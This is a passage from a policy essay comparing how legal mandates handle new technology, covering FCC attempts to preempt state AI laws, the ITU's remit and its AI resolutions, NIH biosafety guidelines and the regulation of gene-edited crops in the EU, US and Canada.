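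In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan asked the FCC to evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with its duties under the Act. By September Carr was publicly suggesting that the FCC might be able to block "heavy handed" state rules, though the experts consulted for Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) doubted it. At the end of that month the FCC included questions about AI in two notices on obstacles to building networks. According to HWG's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025), the FCC asked in one notice whether state AI laws were effectively prohibiting wired telecommunications services. In the other, on wireless networks, it invited commenters to "provide legal theories" for its authority. Agencies often ask for comment on their powers, but this request suggests that the FCC hadn't yet found a legal theory that satisfied it.

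Carr's main candidate was section 253 of the Act, which bars state and local rules that prohibit anyone from providing a telecommunications service, or have that effect. The section usually deals with smaller matters. For example, the FCC's notice on wired networks cites a ruling against Santa Fe, which had charged a telephone company $6,000 a year for a concrete pad measuring 12 feet by 18. Carr described section 253 as protecting "modern infrastructure", but Public Knowledge points out that the statute protects telecommunications services, which don't include chatbots.

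The group then argues that the FCC has undermined itself. Courts have held that an agency can't preempt state rules in a field it has no power to regulate. In 2017 the FCC's Republican majority gave up authority over broadband but also tried to stop states from passing their own net neutrality laws. The D.C. Circuit struck down that blanket ban in 2019 because the FCC had given up the authority it needed to impose it. Since the Sixth Circuit's ruling, the FCC lacks that authority as a matter of law and not just of policy. If it can't regulate the companies that connect people to the internet, it is hard to see how it could regulate software at the other end of the connection.

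Public Knowledge goes too far when it suggests that, because broadband is no longer "telecommunications", AI may not even be an information service. Broadband is itself an information service only because it works by means of telecommunications, so some telecommunications must still be involved. But the group's case against FCC authority over AI doesn't depend on this claim. Even if AI is an information service, the Act gives the FCC hardly any direct power over such services, and the FCC can use its ancillary jurisdiction only to carry out a specific duty. The D.C. Circuit has refused to extend that jurisdiction to copy-protection features in television sets, which are much closer to broadcasting than AI is.

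A narrow version of the claim might hold. If a state forbade telephone companies to use AI to route calls or repair faults, and they couldn't run a service without it, section 253 might apply. This reading would protect carriers from a few clumsy laws and leave almost every state AI law unaffected, including Colorado's.

Industry groups nonetheless urged the FCC to read section 253 broadly, as PYMNTS reports, and a bipartisan coalition of more than 20 state attorneys general opposed them. In their filing, published by the California Attorney General, the coalition noted that AI now ranges from film recommendations to medical diagnosis. They wrote, in a passage quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*, that the agency could not plausibly claim such power unless it was ready to regulate "the entire economy", including driverless vehicles and lawyers' work. The broad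 reading would turn a statute that names telephones and cables into a mandate over nearly everything.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty state ones (Federal Register, 2025). It also told the FCC's chair to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. FedScoop quotes Carr as replying that the FCC would open one and was "open-minded on where that goes". The FCC's deadline was to run from the Commerce Department's publication of a list of objectionable state laws, due on 11 March 2026. The list still hadn't appeared in late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

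The FCC did follow up its inquiry into wired networks. In June 2026 it proposed rules against what its announcement (2026) calls "excessive delays, fees, and other barriers", which section 253 ordinarily covers. It may also be growing more careful about preemption in general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) notes that the agency dropped a plan to let its staff decide novel preemption disputes. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) listed the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws. The list included the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, but nothing from the FCC.

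A president can tell an agency to use its mandate but can't expand that mandate. Before 2024, the FCC might have adopted an adventurous reading of section 253 and asked the courts to defer. After *Loper Bright*, the agency would have to persuade judges that the best reading of a law about telephone service gives it power over AI models.

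## Whether broad wording carries a body into new technology: the ITU

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, defines its field so broadly that similar wording might have spared the FCC its long argument over broadband. The ITU's treaty covers all telecommunications, which plainly includes the internet. But engineers built the internet almost entirely outside the ITU, and governments still disagree about whether the ITU should have any part in running it.

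### From telegraph to telecommunication

Twenty states founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris in 1865. Until then, clerks at many borders had to write each telegram down and hand it over to the next country's network. (The telecoms consultant Anthony Rutkowski, in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, traces the organisation back further, to a meeting of telegraph operators in Vienna in 1850.)

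The union's name and treaty referred only to the telegraph, but it extended its rules to the telephone without much trouble. In 1875 its members had divided their rules into a short treaty and a set of detailed regulations, which telegraph officials could revise at their own conferences. In 1885, nine years after the telephone was invented, the officials added a few paragraphs about it to the regulations.

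Radio needed a separate treaty, partly because its membership differed from the telegraph treaty's. Governments signed this radiotelegraph treaty in Berlin in 1906. The United States had stayed out of the telegraph treaty because private companies ran its telegraphs, but it wanted rules for radio. The two treaties shared an office in Bern until 1932, when a conference in Madrid merged them and renamed the organisation the International Telecommunication Union.

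Even then the official definition of telecommunication referred to telegraph and telephone communication. Members adopted something close to today's wording only in 1947. The ITU's Constitution now defines telecommunication as any "transmission, emission or reception of signs, signals, writing, images and sounds", or of "intelligence of any nature", by wire, radio, optical "or other electromagnetic systems". ("Intelligence" here has its old meaning of news or information.)

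This definition is hard to improve on as a technology-neutral definition of subject matter. It covers emails, video calls and web pages, whether they travel by cable or satellite. It also avoids the FCC's problem of deciding whether broadband is mainly transmission or mainly processing, because any service that transmits falls at least partly within it.

But the ITU had expanded into the telephone and radio before it adopted this wording, so the wording can't have caused that expansion. The definition also gives the ITU no powers. Only the ITU's treaties, which include the Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations, bind its members. Its technical standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a national law makes them compulsory.

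### How the internet grew up elsewhere

The ITU tried to set the standards for computer networks. In 1976 its standards committee approved X.25, a design that suited telephone companies because the network itself kept track of every connection. The committee then worked with the International Organization for Standardization on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards meant to let computers of any make exchange data. Governments backed OSI, and from 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy equipment that supported it.

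By then researchers had a working alternative in TCP/IP, a pair of protocols developed with US military money. It left most of the work to the computers at each end. The research network ARPANET switched to it in January 1983, and a popular version of the Unix operating system soon included it at almost no cost. OSI products arrived late and were complicated. In 1995 the US government dropped its OSI requirement.

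The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has developed the internet's protocols since 1986, has no member states and no formal members. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and participants decide by rough consensus instead of voting.

In May 1997 the ITU's secretary-general hosted the signing of a plan for new internet domain names, with the ITU as keeper of the document. The US secretary of state complained that he had acted without authority from the member governments. In 1998 the US government gave the coordination of domain names to a new California nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), and supervised it under contract until 2016.

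### Dubai, 2012

The International Telecommunication Regulations dated from 1988, when most international traffic was telephone calls between national monopolies. In December 2012 the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise them. Russia, China and several Arab states circulated a draft that would have given governments explicit rights over internet names and addresses, but withdrew it before any vote.

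The remaining provisions were milder. One new article asked members to try to limit unsolicited bulk electronic messages, or spam. A non-binding resolution attached to the treaty said that governments should have an equal role in international internet governance. The regulations also stated that they did not deal with content. Opponents replied that a government can hardly filter spam without looking at content, and that once the treaty mentioned the internet, later conferences would add more provisions about it.

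Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the ITU's updated treaty, 89 did. The 55 that did not sign at the conference included the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and the EU's member states. The new text took effect in 2015 for the states that accepted it, while others stayed with the 1988 version, leaving two versions in force.

### Text, speed, membership or politics

The definition can't explain this, because the ITU has kept its authority over radio frequencies and satellite orbits under the same wording. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, describes a Radio Regulations Board that interprets binding treaty law and settles disputes worth billions of dollars. Governments need a treaty for radio because they already license transmitters, and two transmitters on the same frequency jam each other even when their owners don't intend it. Computer networks don't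 need one, because they can exchange data as soon as their engineers agree on a protocol.

Speed explains the 1980s better than it explains the years since 2001. OSI had to satisfy national delegations and rival manufacturers, while TCP/IP's developers could test a change and publish it. But since 2001 the ITU has had a procedure that can approve a technical standard in about two months, and the internet's engineers have not moved their work there. If slowness had been the main obstacle, some of them would probably have moved.

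Membership probably mattered more. The ITU consisted of governments and the telephone monopolies many of them owned, and those monopolies had good reasons to prefer a network they controlled and could charge for by the minute. The university researchers who built the early internet had no seat. Companies and universities can now join the ITU's sectors, but only member states vote at its plenipotentiary conference, which meets every four years to amend the ITU's treaties and set its priorities.

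Politics explains most of what has happened since 1997. The US government chose to create ICANN rather than let the ITU coordinate domain names, and so many governments rejected the Dubai text that it couldn't serve as a common rule. Neither decision depended on what "telecommunication" means. The definition did matter in one way, because it is too broad to exclude the internet and so lets any member raise the subject again at the next conference.

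### Who should decide about the internet

The Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the IETF and attends ITU conferences as an observer, makes the fullest case against a wider remit. In a background paper, the society notes that the ITU's mandate began with international telecommunications and that its work has spread since 1998 into information and communication technologies (ICTs) and the internet (Internet Society, 2026). The society wants the ITU to do more work on affordable access, since 2.2 billion people are still offline. But it objects to the ITU taking over protocols, domain names and the terms on which networks connect, because open bodies already handle these and anyone can use their standards without paying a membership fee.

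The society also opposes plans to make senders of internet traffic pay the networks that deliver it. It expects this to raise costs for small operators and harm users in developing countries. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the IETF's technical direction, made a related argument during a UN review in 2025. According to CADE's *IAB submits input to the WSIS+20 Elements Paper*, the board warned that "multilateral" wording would sideline companies, academics, engineers and civil society groups.

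These bodies are defending their own role as well as the internet, but that doesn't make them wrong. The IETF's record is good, and a bad protocol can't do much harm if nobody has to adopt it.

States that want a wider remit for the ITU argue first about representation. At the ITU, Malawi and the United States each have one vote. In the IETF, influence goes to people whose employers can spare them for years of technical work, and most of those employers are large companies in rich countries. The IETF is open to everyone, but a ministry with two network engineers is less able to take part. Until 2016 these states could also point out that ICANN worked under contract to the US government, and it is still a California corporation subject to US law. Some of them also want help with spam, fraud and the cost of carrying foreign traffic, which their own regulators struggle to control.

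These complaints go back at least to the UN summits on the information society in 2003 and 2005. APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society*, a blog post by a participant, describes intense arguments there about internet governance. The compromise was an Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and engineers can discuss policy but can't make binding decisions.

The argument about representation is strong, but the ITU isn't necessarily the remedy. Governments hold the votes at the ITU, and some of those most eager for a wider remit block large parts of the internet at home. More funding for engineers from poor countries to take part in the IETF would address much of the complaint without giving those governments a say over protocols.

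Alexander, who as a US official managed the end of the US contract with ICANN, thinks the open battles are fading, but that may be too hopeful. Two days before the 2026 conference, African countries filed a proposal on how the ITU reviews its telecommunication regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals would have reopened treaty negotiations or ended the review.

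### Resolution 214 and the work on AI

AI fits the ITU's definition of telecommunication less well than the internet did. A user's question to a chatbot and the chatbot's answer both travel by telecommunication, but the model produces the answer by computation. The phrase "transmission, emission or reception" does not describe training a model or testing it for dangerous abilities. A state that wanted the ITU to regulate AI itself would have to stretch the definition about as far as the FCC would have to stretch its law on telephone service.

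Members dealt with this at the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest by adopting *Resolution 214*, which names AI but ties it to communications. Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* calls it the ITU's first resolution specifically on AI. Under the resolution, the ITU should continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs", and do so "within its mandate and core competencies". In practice, this means using AI to make networks more efficient and building networks that can support AI. The resolution doesn't define AI, and it lists other bodies already working on the subject, including UNESCO and the OECD.

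According to Rutkowski, the drafts came from governments rather than ITU officials: the United States and Canada jointly, and Europe. Those governments had mostly resisted a larger ITU role on the internet. By naming AI, the resolution extended the ITU's role in some ways and limited it in others.

Other ITU conferences then added their own texts. Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft new Resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024) covered AI standards "in support of" telecommunications and listed a State Department official as the contact. The standards assembly in New Delhi made AI a priority in October 2024 and adopted eight new resolutions, as ITU's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024) announced. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* describes another resolution, proposed by Egypt, on technical help for developing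 countries.

| Date | ITU conference | Text on AI | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Plenipotentiary, Bucharest | Resolution 214 | AI for networks, networks for AI |
| October 2024 | Standards assembly, New Delhi | Resolution 101 | AI standards |
| November 2025 | Development conference, Baku | Resolution 91 | Help for developing countries |
| November 2026 | Plenipotentiary, Doha | Six proposals to change Resolution 214 | Whether to narrow or update the 2022 text |

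By March 2026 the secretariat was doing a great deal of AI work under these texts. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 100 AI activities and over 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in development. Some are close to the ITU's traditional work, such as standards for using machine learning to balance traffic in mobile networks. Others are further from it, such as support for an AI advice service for small farmers in Lesotho, planned AI clubs in African schools, and standards being developed on security and identity for AI agents. The AI for Good summit, the ITU's best-known AI activity, and a UN event held alongside it together drew more than 11,000 people from 169 countries in 2025.

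The ITU also gained a role in AI governance, though not through its own definition. The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel on AI, and the ITU became part of the joint secretariat for both. The report describes the ITU's AI work as resting on mandates from "multiple ITU and United Nations (UN) resolutions". An organisation whose treaty is about telecommunication can therefore take on AI governance tasks when another body assigns them. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, this looks more like conversion than drift.

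All of this is advice, training, voluntary standards and meetings, none of which lets the ITU order an AI company to do anything or stop the release of a dangerous model. For supporters of neutral mandates, that is a disappointing result from one of the widest definitions in international law. In fairness, nobody intended the ITU to control AI hazards, so its lack of power over them isn't strictly a gap.

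The sums were small. In March 2026, the ITU secretariat asked to spend 1 million of the 10.8 million Swiss francs saved in 2025 on AI (*Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation*, 2026). The request was about 0.6% of one year's regular budget. The money was meant to reinforce the ITU's "leadership in AI and innovation" and support discussion of ethical and inclusive AI.

By May the ITU had revised its paper to restrict the same amount to consultants and short-term staff for AI for Good. The revised paper dropped the language about leadership and ethics and required a report to the Doha conference on how the platform could be sustained. It also raised the sum for clearing a backlog of satellite applications from 0.5 million to 1 million francs. Those applications were taking about 14 months, against a target of about four, and satellite operators have no other body to apply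 to.

The ITU's 48-member Council allocated the savings at that session and noted the report on AI. In its summary of the session, ITU (2026) wrote that the organisation advances trusted AI "through standards", where the March report had said "through standards, policy and global coordination". The change could be ordinary shortening, but it fits a wider dispute over whether to confine the ITU to its technical mandate. RCC, a regional group of communications administrations that includes Russia's, reported that this dispute was part of the reason a working group had failed to agree on a draft strategic plan.

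### "Super intelligence" in Doha

The US position had changed sharply by then. When the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the AI scientific panel in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against (AP, 2026). For the ITU's conference in Doha that November, the United States proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" in Resolution 214 with "super intelligence". According to Rutkowski, who opposed the proposal, it would also have removed references to shared concerns and barred the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics.

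The new term, "superintelligence", usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, which a program that balances traffic in a mobile network does not have. Read literally, the revised resolution would no longer have described almost everything the ITU did with AI. The bar on governance work would have had a more immediate effect, because it would have conflicted with the ITU's role in the two UN bodies.

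Five other proposals competed with it, from the African Telecommunications Union, the European regional group CEPT, Australia, the Arab states, and China, India and Vietnam jointly. Rutkowski calls all five modest. China and India therefore wanted smaller changes than the United States did to a text of partly American origin.

The American side had a respectable argument. The ITU has a small budget and a satellite backlog, and several other bodies work on AI ethics. The Internet Society also wanted the ITU to keep its AI studies within its technical remit and coordinate them with work elsewhere. But a government can ask for both without banning a subject, and the existing words "within its mandate and core competencies" already gave it a basis for objecting to any activity that went too far.

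The conference ran from 9 to 27 November and re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, unopposed as secretary-general. Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026) reported that her opening speech urged delegates to help countries with technologies that are advancing faster than institutions can adapt. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the priorities that delegates agreed. On AI, the ITU is to promote secure and interoperable use, support international standards and best practices that make communications technology more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills. Other priorities include submarine cables, affordable access, disaster communications and radio frequencies for lunar exploration.

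The adopted text of the resolution isn't public, so the list supports only tentative inferences. Its use of "AI" suggests that the American term failed, while the absence of AI governance and ethics suggests that the American objection may have had some effect. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, the collected decisions of the conference, on 27 November but restricted them to authorised users. The ITU's closing announcement didn't explain what had happened to the internet proposals either.

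Of the ITU's 194 members, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. That is 88% of those present, compared with 62% of the delegations entitled to sign in Dubai. This is an improvement, but a smaller one than it appears, because resolutions bind governments far less than the treaty text at stake in Dubai did. The 21 delegations that didn't sign did not necessarily all object, since some may have left early or lacked the authority to sign.

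### Four years between conferences

Members adopted Resolution 214 in October 2022, less than seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The next plenipotentiary at which they could amend it was four years away, enough time for AI time horizons to double about 13 times at METR's current rate. If a fault appears at a random point in the cycle, members wait two years on average for the next conference, and four more if they can't agree there.

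In this case the delay did little harm. The resolution doesn't define AI, set a threshold or describe a technique, so ChatGPT didn't make any of it obsolete. The secretariat started work on generative AI and AI agents under the existing text. The standards and development conferences also filled in details between plenipotentiary conferences, but they can direct only their own parts of the ITU and can't rewrite a plenipotentiary resolution. A binding rule about AI models would become outdated much faster than Resolution 214 did, so a four-year revision cycle would suit it badly.

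Treaty text takes far longer to repair. Members ordered a review of the 1988 telecommunication regulations in 1998 and adopted new ones in Dubai in 2012, 14 years later. For states that still haven't accepted the new text, the repair has taken 28 years so far. Members last amended the Constitution and its companion Convention in 2010. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) proposes no change to either treaty and recommends revising resolutions instead, as "more dynamic mechanisms".

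That is the usual argument for a layered mandate, and here a government made it because it wanted to use the lower layer to remove work from the ITU. Amending the Constitution requires approval by two-thirds of the accredited delegations, then ratification. A resolution needs neither, so a government whose views have changed since 2022 could try to end the ITU's work on AI governance at a single conference, without changing the definition of telecommunication.

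## Whether regulating a technique catches the hazard: biosafety and gene technology

US biosafety rules began with a single laboratory technique, in contrast to the ITU's very broad subject and few powers. In 1973 biologists cut DNA from one organism, joined it to DNA from another and copied the resulting "recombinant DNA" inside bacteria. Some scientists in the field worried that they might accidentally create a new disease, and in 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that year and issued guidelines in June 1976.

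### Fifty years of one trigger

The guidelines sorted experiments by risk, gave each class a level of containment, from an ordinary bench to a sealed laboratory, and banned a few kinds. Whether they applied at all depended on the technique, so they covered a scientist who spliced a harmless gene into a harmless bacterium but not one who grew natural plague bacteria.

The first fault to appear in the NIH guidelines was that they covered too much. Most recombinant experiments proved no more dangerous than the organisms used in them, and in December 1978 NIH exempted whole classes of work. The correction took at most two and a half years. NIH could make it alone because the guidelines are a condition of its grants, not a statute.

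The next fault was that the guidelines did not cover fully synthetic genes. By the 2000s, machines could build long stretches of DNA from chemicals, so a laboratory could have a gene made to order without joining anything that came from a living thing. A synthetic gene can do whatever the same gene made by recombinant methods can do. NIH proposed adding synthetic DNA and RNA to the guidelines in March 2009, adopted the change in September 2012 and put it into force in March 2013, so the repair took three and a half years to adopt and four to take effect. To keep the change from covering too much, NIH exempted most synthetic molecules that can neither copy themselves nor insert themselves into a genome.

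A later update, covering gene drives, went faster. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. The guidelines already covered organisms with gene drives as recombinant, but had no specific containment rules for organisms designed to spread. According to a notice in the Federal Register, NIH outlined changes in August 2023 and set 30 September 2024 as their start date, less than 14 months later.

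The committee had spent much of its later years reviewing gene therapy trials, which the Food and Drug Administration also reviewed. NIH proposed to cut the duplication in August 2018, and a notice from NIH (2019) made the changes final the following April. The committee became the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee. NIH described the new body as a forum for emerging biotechnology in an announcement reproduced in MABioN's *Too Shy to Ask the Listserv* (2025). It can discuss any new technique without waiting for a change to its charter. As at the ITU, the wider subject brought no extra power, but unlike the ITU, the committee also lost an existing task, the review of individual gene therapy trials.

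### Pathogens that nobody engineered

Natural pathogens are the largest gap in the NIH guidelines. A US laboratory that grew one needed no approval under the guidelines, however deadly the organism, if it used no recombinant or synthetic DNA. In 2004, researchers at a Beijing institute caught the natural SARS virus in the laboratory and passed it on, and one of the nine people infected died.

Other rules fill part of this gap. Some university committees voluntarily review work on natural pathogens, and a separate law covers the most feared agents. A standard US laboratory safety manual also exists, but it is advisory, as Lingenfelter (2026) notes in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*. Lingenfelter judges the whole system by whether "comparable biological risk" gets comparable oversight wherever it occurs, a test that a trigger based on technique is almost bound to fail.

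Regulating the technique made more sense in 1976 than it does now. Microbiologists had long experience of containing plague and tuberculosis but none of containing recombinant organisms, so the technique marked the limit of their knowledge fairly well. That is probably the best argument for naming any new technology in a mandate, including AI. But people learn about a technique as they use it, and the mandate's scope won't narrow to reflect what they learn unless somebody has the job of revising it.

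NIH began a full revision on 9 September 2025. In announcing it, NIH promised to address risks beyond recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids. It held six regional listening sessions, and on 19 August 2026 published a draft policy, set out in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), that would replace the guidelines. The draft covers laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves any of the following:

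- natural bacteria, viruses, fungi or parasites that cause disease in people
- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, other than plants
- toxins, prions and similar proteins
- cells or organisms, other than plants, that contain any of these

The new trigger is therefore mostly a harm, with a list of materials attached. The draft's definition of genetic modification includes radiation, chemicals and "passaging", in which researchers grow an organism through many generations and let it mutate. A definition this wide leaves little to gain from switching techniques, as Burk described European seed companies doing. The draft also has a category for "novel" agents that don't exist in nature, and one of its examples is organisms designed with the help of AI. A local committee couldn't approve work on a novel agent with no established containment level until NIH had set one.

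Because a harm trigger covers so much, NIH paired it with lighter review. A comparison table from NIH (2026) shows that a single committee member could approve certain low-risk work, although the current guidelines forbid approval by one member. Local committees could also lower containment for moderately dangerous organisms without asking NIH. In return, institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website.

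Defining the harm as harm to human health excludes genetically modified plants and plant diseases that don't infect people. Research on an engineered blight that might ruin a harvest without making anyone ill would therefore lose a layer of review it has today.

Comments closed on 19 October. A timetable in NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for autumn 2026, to take effect six months after publication. The gap is as old as the guidelines, because laboratory workers were catching natural diseases long before anyone spliced a gene. The repair time looks short only when measured from the official announcement in September 2025.

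The revised guidelines would still bind only institutions that receive NIH funding. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the current guidelines apply to all research with these molecules at an organisation that receives NIH support for any such research, including projects that NIH doesn't fund. The draft would extend this to institutions that receive NIH funding for any purpose. NIH can only encourage companies that receive none to comply.

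### One lettuce under three laws

Crop regulation allows a cleaner comparison, because the European Union, the United States and Canada chose three different triggers for regulating the same plants. Suppose a breeder uses gene editing to delete ten letters of DNA from one gene in a lettuce, so that its leaves brown more slowly after cutting. The finished plant contains no DNA from another species, and radiation could have produced the same deletion by chance.

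The European Union regulates by technique. Its 2001 directive covers organisms genetically altered in ways that don't occur naturally through mating or recombination, and requires a risk assessment and authorisation before anyone plants or sells them. It exempts mutagenesis, which breeders had practised for decades by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. Gene editing, which came later, also causes mutations. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover mutagenesis methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001.

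The edited lettuce was therefore a genetically modified organism, while an irradiated lettuce with the same deletion, and probably many that acquired it by accident, was not. The court drew this line because the directive rests on the precautionary principle, and the judges thought the new methods might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes. But an inspector can't enforce the difference. A 2023 report by the EU's network of testing laboratories stressed that no analytical method can tell apart plants with identical DNA, whatever process produced them. The breeder may be the only person who knows which technique was used.

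A European Commission study in 2021 found that the law was unfit for regulating certain edited plants and that its requirements could be "disproportionate or inadequate". The Commission proposed a new law on 5 July 2023, and legislators signed the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July, but according to the Commission, the supporting rules that make it operational are due by 17 July 2028. The regulation was adopted almost eight years after the court's ruling and will apply about ten years after it, and until then the edited lettuce still counts as a GMO.

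The new regulation divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants count as equivalent to conventional ones if the changes stay within numerical limits:

- A breeder who edits at a chosen spot may delete any number of letters, but may substitute or insert no more than 20 at a time.
- There may be at most three such edits in any one protein-coding sequence, leaving aside stretches that don't code for protein.
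- The total may not exceed 20 for each set of chromosomes.

Separate conditions govern the insertion of genes from related plants that breeders could have crossed. The lettuce has only one deletion, so it qualifies easily. It is exempt from the GMO rules, but its breeder must obtain an official declaration and label the seed, and organic farmers may not grow it. Any plant that exceeds the limits falls into category 2 and remains subject to the GMO rules.

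The law firm Osborne Clarke describes this as regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how breeders made them, but that is true only of the second step. A plant's edits are counted only if it was made with particular techniques, and organisms outside the plant groups covered can't qualify at all. The Commission's old GMO rules still apply in full to edited animals, microbes and fungi.

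The numbers are also imperfect proxies for an edit's effect. Changing one letter of DNA can make a plant tolerate a herbicide, while deleting thousands may do nothing noticeable. The legislators evidently saw this, because they barred plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide from category 1, whatever the size of the edit. Their reason for excluding herbicide-tolerant plants is that careless use of them breeds resistant weeds, "regardless of the breeding technique". By that reasoning, a herbicide-tolerant plant bred using radiation deserves the same scrutiny, but it gets none under this law.

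However, the Commission can update the equivalence criteria through delegated acts as science advances. If 20 letters proves to be the wrong limit, correcting it may take less than the eight years the last correction took.

In **the United States**, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, has asked since 1987 whether an engineered organism might be a plant pest. That test sounds as if it is based on harm, but in practice APHIS's rules depended mainly on whether the developer had used DNA from a pest. The rules covered most early engineered crops, because developers usually inserted genes using a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants.

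Genetic engineering methods then changed. In 2011 APHIS concluded that it had no authority under these rules over a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass, whose developer had inserted the genes with a "gene gun" and used no pest DNA. In April 2016 it reached a similar conclusion about a white button mushroom that a Penn State scientist had edited to brown more slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology* records the department's view that techniques such as genome editing don't involve plant pests.

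The mushroom became famous, but the grass is better evidence of a gap. Nobody had a convincing account of how a slow-browning mushroom could do harm. A grass that survives weedkiller and sheds pollen on the wind is a plausible nuisance, and the agency lost sight of it because a company had changed its delivery method. (In the EU the mushroom would still be a GMO even after 2028, because it is a fungus.)

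APHIS issued its final rule in May 2020, after nearly 15 years of proposals (Daily Intake, *Federal Court Vacates APHIS GMO Movement Rule*, 2025). The new rule dropped the pest-DNA test, exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could achieve, and had APHIS review most others for their possible effects. Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal court in California annulled the rule, partly because the agency had not analysed conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption for conventional breeding (Beveridge & Diamond, *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*). The judge let earlier decisions stand because at least 99 plants had already received exemptions.

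After the court vacated its 2020 rule, APHIS reopened its old procedures between 8 January and 3 March 2025 (*Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*). If the fault in the old rules was public when the first proposals appeared, it is now about 21 years old, and the 2020 rule fixed it for only four and a half years. The plaintiffs thought the 2020 rule's exemptions were too generous, but the restored trigger may give APHIS less authority over some edited plants than that rule did, because a plant with many large edits and no pest DNA can fall completely outside the trigger.

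**Canada** regulates plants with novel traits, whatever method the breeder used. Since the 1990s, regulators have assessed whether a trait is new to that species in Canada and whether the plant could harm the environment. They apply a parallel test to new foods. In 1995 they assessed a herbicide-tolerant canola that breeders had produced with chemical mutagenesis, a plant that the EU's GMO directive would have exempted.

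The weakness of this trigger is the word "novel". Breeders complained for years that they couldn't tell in advance whether it covered an ordinary improvement, and gene editing made the question urgent. The government consulted on new guidance in 2021 and issued it for food in 2022 and for planting in 2023. Under that guidance, the slow-browning lettuce would generally need no pre-market assessment unless the change raised a specific safety or environmental concern. Organic farmers objected that developers would decide for themselves whether their plants were exempt, and that there would be no compulsory public register of gene-edited crops.

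The contrast is sharpest when the trait changes as well as the technique.

| Plant | EU, 2001 directive | EU, from July 2028 | US, plant-pest rules | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-browning lettuce, edited | Full GMO procedure | Declaration, then treated mostly as conventional | Outside, if it has no pest DNA | Usually no assessment |
| Same lettuce, by radiation | Exempt | Exempt | Outside | Usually no assessment |
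| Herbicide-tolerant lettuce, edited | Full GMO procedure | GMO rules, with some adjustments | Outside, if it has no pest DNA | Assessment |
| Same herbicide-tolerant lettuce, by radiation | Exempt | Exempt | Outside | Assessment |

Only Canada regulates the same trait the same way regardless of technique, and only Canada is stricter in both cases with the plant more likely to be hazardous. This supports the case for mandates that name harms. The American experience complicates that case, because "plant pest" also names a harm. APHIS's drafters turned it into a test of whether a plant was made with material from a plant pest, and that test became outdated as other technical details do.

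Canada's repair took about two years, compared with eight in the EU, largely because Canadian officials only had to revise guidance. But the difference also arose partly from what made the repairs necessary. In Canada, the problem was uncertainty about a broad word, which guidance can reduce. In the EU, the court had read the directive as clearly covering the edited lettuce, so no guideline could exclude it.

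### Lists of dangerous agents

Governments can also regulate specific organisms by name. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress strengthened the select agent programme, which covers several dozen listed pathogens and toxins. A laboratory that holds one must register, allow inspections and have its staff vetted, and violations can lead to prison. The rules apply regardless of who funds the work and cover both natural and engineered organisms. The government must review the list at least every two years.

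A duty to review doesn't require regulators to act quickly. SARS spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, but US health officials didn't propose listing the virus until 2009 and didn't list it until 2012. In the meantime, a laboratory could work on the natural virus without coming under either the select agent rules or the NIH guidelines.

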